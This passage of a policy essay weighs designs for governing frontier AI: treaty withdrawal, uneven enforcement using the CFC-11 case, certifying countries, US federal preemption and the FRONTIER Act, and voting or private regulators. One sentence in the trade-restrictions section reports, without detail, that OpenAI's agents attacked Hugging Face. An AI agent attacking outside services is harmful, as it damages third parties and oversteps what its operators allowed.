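By a rough calculation, this could happen in ten years if the number of operations a model requires halved every eight months. A good home computer can perform about 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 3 × 10²¹ in a year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today needs about 32,000 times as many, and fifteen halvings would bring it within the computer's yearly capacity. Inspectors who had begun by monitoring a few hundred data centres would then have to monitor everyone who owned such a computer.

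AI Impacts answers that progress in training methods would slow dramatically during a long pause, because money and talent would move to other industries. If each halving took two years, the same fall would take thirty years. AI Impacts also finds that governments have held back other technologies for about fifty years through ordinary regulation, without a police state. Few of those technologies could spread as software, so they are an imperfect guide to AI.

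Countries can also leave most treaties. Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol, and a party to the Montreal Protocol can leave on a year's notice once it has been bound for four years. The right to leave makes a mistaken treaty much less likely to be permanent, but it also weakens the protection a correct treaty gives against a catastrophe that one country can cause. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. Sunset clauses have the same drawback, because any power that disliked a sound ban could refuse to renew it.

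### One rule, uneven enforcement

Even under a single rulebook, some countries can regulate more weakly than others, because they can apply the same text with different degrees of care. The ozone treaty is a well-measured example. Nearly every country belongs to it, and by 2010 all of them were supposed to have stopped making CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers had used to make insulating foam.

In May 2018, scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that global emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly a quarter, since 2012. Governments were still reporting almost no production. In 2019, a second team used air samples from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to show that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong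 and Hebei. This explained at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile found Chinese foam companies that admitted using the gas, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

China's government inspected factories, closed illegal production sites and tightened its monitoring. Emissions from eastern China fell to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, returning to their pre-2013 level. Worldwide emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019. Scientists concluded that the world had probably avoided a substantial delay in the recovery of the ozone layer.

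The common rule helped, because China had already promised to stop production and other governments could hold it to that promise. But the violations lasted for at least five years, and only China could end them. The ozone layer could tolerate that delay, but the world might not have that long after someone trained a dangerous model. Foreign monitoring stations could also detect the illegal gas as it drifted past. A large data centre is hard to hide because of the electricity it uses, but outsiders can't easily tell what is being trained there.

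The earlier example can include enforcement. Suppose each of five countries has a 5% chance of failing to enforce a ban that it has adopted. Under a single rulebook, the share of dangerous activities that go ahead somewhere rises from 10% to 30%:

0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.95⁵) = 0.30.

With five independent regimes that have the same weakness, the share rises from 41% to 54%. The single rulebook is still safer against harms that spread, but two-thirds of the remaining danger now comes from enforcement, which improving the rulebook's text would not fix.

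### What was on the table in 2026?

None of the main proposals of 2026 would create a single rulebook for all of AI. The United States and China have agreed to the least demanding of them. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House text uses "super intelligence" wherever the Chinese text uses "AI".

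The US and China need domestic reporting rules before the channel can carry much information. Paul Triolo, a China specialist interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both countries would first have to make their major AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to share. California's law already requires some of this reporting, but it lets only American officials receive copies. Other experts told VOA that they did not expect the two countries to discuss comprehensive AI governance. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September agreement might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

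The talks have since widened a little. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech on 10 November that a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Sharing methods could improve both countries' tests, but it could also give them the same blind spots. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

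Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in a September essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and then seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Companies can abandon voluntary commitments, so these promises could fail in many ways but are unlikely to make a mistake irreversible.

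The bans on superintelligence that MIRI and ControlAI propose come closest to a rule nobody could escape. They would cover only one activity, but they are meant to bind everyone, if necessary by military force. A country that came to believe the ban was a mistake could not safely withdraw to test that belief. It would first have to persuade the others, perhaps with little evidence, because the ban would have prevented the experiments that could have provided it.

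## Can a shared minimum keep the insurance and limit the danger?

A shared minimum, which countries may exceed, would cover only activities whose harm could spread and be impossible to undo. Whether this is safer than the alternatives depends on how well governments can tell which activities belong under it.

Take again the five regimes that each wrongly permit 10% of dangerous activities and wrongly ban 30% of safe ones. Suppose governments put 80% of the dangerous activities and 10% of the safe ones under a minimum with the same error rates, and the five regimes decide separately on the rest. The share of dangerous activities that go ahead somewhere is then

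0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.41 = 0.16,

and the world loses about 3% of safe activities. If a catastrophe is ten times as bad as a lost benefit, the expected loss is 0.19, roughly half the loss under a single rulebook (0.37) or five separate regimes (0.41). But if governments sort activities no better than a coin toss would, the loss is 0.39, and the single rulebook does slightly better.

### Certifying countries

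A shared minimum also needs a way to bind countries that would rather ignore it. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose an international organisation that would certify jurisdictions rather than companies or individual AI projects. Governments would agree on minimum standards for overseeing advanced AI, and each would then write and enforce its own rules. The organisation would check whether each jurisdiction's oversight met the standards.

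Trade restrictions would give governments a reason to seek certification. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Trager and colleagues suggest that certification could depend on applying both restrictions, so a certified country that traded freely with an uncertified one could lose its own certificate.

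The idea comes partly from aviation. The FAA rates other countries' aviation authorities against international standards, and it downgraded Mexico in May 2021. Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until the FAA restored the rating in September 2023, which gave Mexico's government a strong reason to improve its oversight, although it still wrote its own laws.

The pressure on a country to join depends on which others do. Suppose a country makes $8 billion a year in profit from exports that use AI, and could earn another $5 billion a year by hosting developers that stricter countries had turned away. It would lose money by staying outside the scheme only if certified countries bought more than five-eighths of those exports. A few small countries therefore could not expect many others to join a scheme they started, but one that included the United States, China and the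 EU would be hard to refuse.

Trade restrictions are weakest against some of the dangers that matter most. The proposal covers only civilian AI, so it would not restrain a military laboratory. Customs officers cannot stop someone from downloading a model's weights, and China can make some of its own chips. A government can also be certified and still miss problems. California already had its frontier AI law when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so a certifier would probably have approved the state's oversight.

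### The American dispute over state laws

The United States spent much of 2026 arguing about a similar design for its own states. Congress can override state laws (*preemption*), so a federal AI law could either set a minimum that states may exceed or be the only rule.

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years it would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says that the main duties in California's, New York's and Illinois's frontier laws would become federal. State attorneys general could help enforce them, so that the federal government would not be "a single point of failure". This would guard against weak enforcement but not against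 a mistaken rule, because all the enforcers would apply the same one.

The sponsors then split up the draft, as Saxena (2026) recounts in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. On 23 July they introduced its safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with a narrower preemption clause. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November's elections, and on 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill. Broadband Breakfast reports that the outline calls for "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would remain in force. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

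| Version | State laws it would override | Could states be stricter with frontier developers? | Does the override expire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June draft | Those that specifically regulate how developers build AI models | No | Yes, after three years |
| July bill | New duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | Not in those three areas | Trahan's summary gives no end date |
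| November outline | Weaker ones | Yes | Full text unpublished at the end of November |

A floor would preserve more insurance than the number of strict states might suggest. California is home to several of the leading developers, so if the federal minimum missed a danger, the state could regulate much of the industry without waiting for Congress. The July bill, by contrast, would bar California from adding new duties in the three areas the bill covers.

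Technology companies want a single standard because a shared minimum would still leave them with differing state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, of which about $561 billion would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate relies on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and it is of little use for judging the cost of letting states add to a law that covers only the largest developers.

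Someone would also have to decide which state laws are "more protective". This is easy when one law allows 72 hours for an incident report and another allows 15 days. It would be harder if a state required developers to publish the full results of their biological weapons tests while federal law let them withhold dangerous details. The state law would give the public more information but might also help an attacker. If courts have to settle such questions one at a time, companies may wait years to learn which rule applies.

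Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, would divide regulatory authority by type of harm. At a debate on 1 December, covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he said states should keep authority over matters such as children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. This is close to the distinction between contained and spreading harm, and it would let states experiment where a mistake would mostly affect the state that made it.

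However, a local harm can result from how a developer trained the model. Charlie Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) gives the example of state laws meant to make chatbots safe for children. These laws apply to the companies that operate chatbots, but those companies might be able to comply only by changing how the model is trained. Bullock thinks courts would look at what such a law does, whatever its wording, because the Supreme Court once struck down a California ban on selling certain meat on the grounds that it in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated. A court could therefore have used the June draft to void a state law about an entirely local harm.

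Bullock would accept a federal law that replaced only the state rules on the subjects it covered. He considered the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption so broad that passing it would do more harm than good. The July bill was somewhat closer to his position. At the December debate, neither Fiefia nor the privacy advocate Alan Butler expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

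### What if the minimum is wrong?

The main objection to a shared minimum is that it is still one rule, so everyone suffers if it is wrong. Countries can exceed the minimum, but that helps only when it is too weak. Even then, a stricter country protects itself only from harms that stay within borders and from developers it can regulate. If the minimum wrongly bans something, no country may permit it, so nobody can produce the evidence that would show the mistake.

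A minimum can also become too weak without anyone changing it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and lets an official in the Commerce Department raise that threshold, but not lower it. The official must consider better training methods, which usually make a lower threshold necessary. Congress would have to pass another law to set one.

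The bill does improve on the states' revenue test. It applies its stricter duties to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million over the previous three years. A well-funded company with few customers is therefore less likely to avoid them, though one with no customers still would.

Political bargaining tends to produce a minimum that companies already meet. The think tank CSIS finds in *Toward a Federal Framework* that the American states' more demanding AI bills have failed, while modest ones that resemble existing industry practice have become law. CSIS suggests that the states' experiments could provide a blueprint for federal legislation. The experiments show which rules can pass, but they provide much less evidence about whether stricter rules would have prevented more harm, since those never took effect.

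Companies can also satisfy a weak minimum without doing much. Bullock says that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only briefly and in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for these documents, which is a good reason to want a federal law even though the state laws look similar.

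A weak standard can even make a product less safe than it would be with no standard, as Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2026). In their model, one company develops a general-purpose AI system and a second adapts it for a particular use, such as medical advice. Both can invest in safety, and they share the revenue. If a regulator sets a low standard for the second company alone, the first may invest less in safety and leave the second to make up the difference.

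In a simplified example, each unit of safety adds 20 to a product's revenue, which a developer and an app company split equally. Providing x units costs a company x². With no standard, each provides 5 units, because a sixth would cost it 11 and bring it only 10. The product then has 10 units of safety, and each company earns 100 − 25 = 75.

Now a regulator requires the finished product to have at least 8 units of safety, and holds only the app company responsible. If the developer provides nothing, the app company has to provide all 8. It earns 80 − 64 = 16, but that is better than leaving the market. The developer gets 80 without spending anything, which is more than 75, so it stops investing in safety. The standard has reduced the product's safety from 10 units to 8.

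A stronger standard for both companies has the opposite effect. If the developer must provide 10 units and the finished product must have 20, each company spends 100 and receives 200. Safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without a rule, because neither can leave the work to the other. Laufer and his co-authors also find that well-placed standards can benefit every company they apply to.

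This is a warning for proposals that let states regulate only how companies use AI. The June draft would have barred states from regulating the development of smaller models too, while the new federal safety duties applied only to large frontier developers. A weak state rule for companies that use a smaller model might then have led the model's developer to do less about safety. The result is less worrying for catastrophic risks. Customers will seldom pay much extra to prevent a disaster that would mostly harm strangers, so companies may already provide little of that kind of safety, and even a weak standard could improve on it.

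### Several judges, one decision

Governments could make a wrong minimum less likely by asking several regulators to judge each activity and binding all of them to the majority's view. With five independent regulators, a dangerous activity goes ahead only if at least three wrongly permit it. When each has an error rate of q = 0.1, the probability is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086,

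or about 0.9%. The three terms cover the cases where exactly three, four and five regulators are wrong. The same calculation with r = 0.3 gives wrongful bans on 16% of safe activities. Both rates are lower than a single regulator's. Sah and Stiglitz's two structures, in which any one member can approve or all must, are the extremes of the same scale.

| Approvals needed | Dangerous activities that go ahead | Safe activities lost | Loss if C = 10B | Loss if C = 50B |
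|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 41% | 0.24% | 0.41 | 2.05 |
| Two of five | 8.1% | 3.1% | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 16% | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Four of five | 0.05% | 47% | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| All five | 0.001% | 83% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Requiring three approvals is better than requiring two only if C, the harm from a catastrophe, is more than about 16 times B, the benefit lost through a wrongful ban.

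Voting lets five regulators look for different problems, but it applies one decision to the whole world. It wrongly bans 16% of safe activities, and no country can then allow one of them to show that the ban was a mistake.

The gain in accuracy also depends on the regulators making different mistakes. If they judge alike in 80% of cases and independently in the rest, the majority wrongly permits 8.2% of dangerous activities and wrongly bans 27% of safe ones, hardly better than one regulator. The EU approves many new medicines through a committee with a member from each country. The committee votes if it cannot reach a consensus, and the European Commission's decision then applies throughout the Union. The members bring different expertise, but for each medicine they all rely heavily on the same company's trial data. An AI committee would have the same weakness if its members all relied on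 one developer's safety tests.

Better voting cannot stop dangerous activities that nobody puts to a vote. In the example at the start of this section, replacing the single judge of the minimum with a majority vote of five judges cuts the share of dangerous activities that go ahead from 16% to 8.9%. Governments failed to put more than nine-tenths of the remaining ones under the minimum. Majority voting would also require the United States and China to obey when outvoted, which neither has offered to do.

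Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. A mistaken suspension would end after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding, and the developer could challenge it in court. There is no equivalent deadline for a mistaken decision not to act, and Bullock notes that the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally seemed sceptical of AI safety concerns.

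### Permission to depart from the rule

In *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions*, Romano proposes letting countries depart from the Basel accords after a review, which would restore some diversity of outcome. The other members would keep monitoring how an approved departure affects the world's financial system, and would withdraw permission if it made the system riskier. She expects this to show which rules work best in which circumstances.

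For AI, a country might ask to replace the training threshold with a test of every widely used model. Reviewers could approve a trial and compare the two methods after a year. If the tests found dangerous abilities in models below the threshold, other countries would have a reason to change their own rules. If the tests missed models that the threshold caught, the country could return to the common rule, probably without much harm.

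The procedure also separates approval from adoption. If three of five regulators, including the applicant, must approve a departure, a dangerous one passes no more often than it would under a binding majority vote. But the other regulators don't have to adopt it, so when the harm is contained, they can observe the results without being exposed to it.

Monitoring is much less useful when a departure, such as releasing the weights of more powerful models, could cause a sudden, irreversible failure. Reviewers would have to judge it before it began, so in these cases the procedure differs little from any other licensing system.

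The reviewers may also share the error that the departure is meant to correct. A regulator who distrusted Basel's risk weights in 2005 would have had to persuade colleagues who had just spent six years refining them. Romano's monitoring can catch a departure that reviewers wrongly approve, but it can't show that a refusal was wrong, because the refused departure never takes place. A limited right to run small, reversible trials without approval would partly solve this.

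### Keeping the rule open to change

An expiry date forces legislators to look at a rule again. The June draft's preemption would have ended after three years, which Trahan's office presented as a way to keep Congress involved as the technology changed. Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". If the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as in the earlier example, it falls by a factor of about 23 in three years.

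Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the transparency and audit duties, like the preemption, would have lapsed without renewal, although Trahan's office mentioned an end date only for the preemption. If both ended together, states would regain their powers on the day the federal protections ended, but might need a year or more to pass new laws. Letting only the preemption expire would avoid this gap.

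A government can also fix the goal of a rule and leave the method open. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose that governments set the results they want, such as a low rate of accidents among self-driving cars, and license private regulators that can show they achieve those results. Companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator. Competition would encourage these regulators to invent better methods, including AI tools that monitor a bank's transactions automatically. Hadfield and Clark expect some regulators to work worldwide, getting a licence from each government and adapting their services to its goals.

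Several methods would then operate under one minimum, so a fault in one method would affect only the companies that used it. But letting companies choose their regulator can recreate the problem of the weakest regime. If five private regulators each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model, a developer that can apply to all of them in turn will get 41% of its dangerous models approved. If the government assigns one regulator at random and forbids further applications, the figure stays at 10%. If most companies hire the same regulator, its mistakes become shared errors, as the rating agencies' mistakes did before 2008.

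The FRONTIER Act would create a version of this market. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed *independent verification organisation* to assess whether their precautions were adequate. Each applicant for a licence would propose its own tests and methods, so several approaches could coexist. The government would have to revoke an organisation's licence if the organisation's methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless the organisation had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act on its advice.

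The threat of losing a licence gives verifiers a reason to be strict, but regulators may discover a bad verifier only after a model has failed. Governments can compare private regulators by counting fraudulent payments every month, but they can't compare verifiers by counting catastrophes. They would have to judge verifiers by their methods, which requires the expertise that the market was supposed to supply. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that government should do this work at first, because no independent private market exists yet, and should always keep the authority to act if private checks fail.

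Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, go further in keeping choices open. They think governments should avoid heavy regulation of AI for now but spend whatever it takes to prepare for it, by recruiting experts, gathering information from companies and creating flexible legal powers. They argue that AI might transform society within ten years, that nobody knows which rules it will need, and that competent institutions take years to build. They also warn that regulations are hard to change once in force. A 1992 American law on digital home recording was mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed, because personal computers arrived.

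Events in June 2026 support their case for preparation. Bullock writes that the Commerce Department, worried about a vulnerability in Anthropic's Fable 5 model, used export controls to bar foreign nationals from accessing it, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. Whether or not the danger justified the decision, officials had to improvise with powers not designed for AI, and a prepared government might have had a narrower option.

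Winter and Bullock's strategy keeps wrongful bans rare and easy to reverse, but governments can still permit things they should ban while they wait for clearer evidence. Suppose a testing agency takes three years to build, and the first clear warning comes one year before an irreversible failure. A government that starts building the agency after the warning finishes two years too late, while one that already has the agency has a year to act. If there is no warning, the second government also fails unless its experts recognise the danger from their own tests.

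Winter and Bullock answer the demand for stricter rules now with a version of the weakest-regime argument. They write that restrictions in democracies might not reduce the long-term risk of catastrophe, because authoritarian states would almost certainly continue the research. This is a fair objection to a strict rule in one country, but a weaker one to a minimum that the main AI powers all enforce. Winter and Bullock, however, oppose an international ban on frontier development and think it has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. They would also expect an unprepared government to regulate badly when it had to act. That concern applies to an international minimum too, since each country would need enough experts to tell whether the others were complying.
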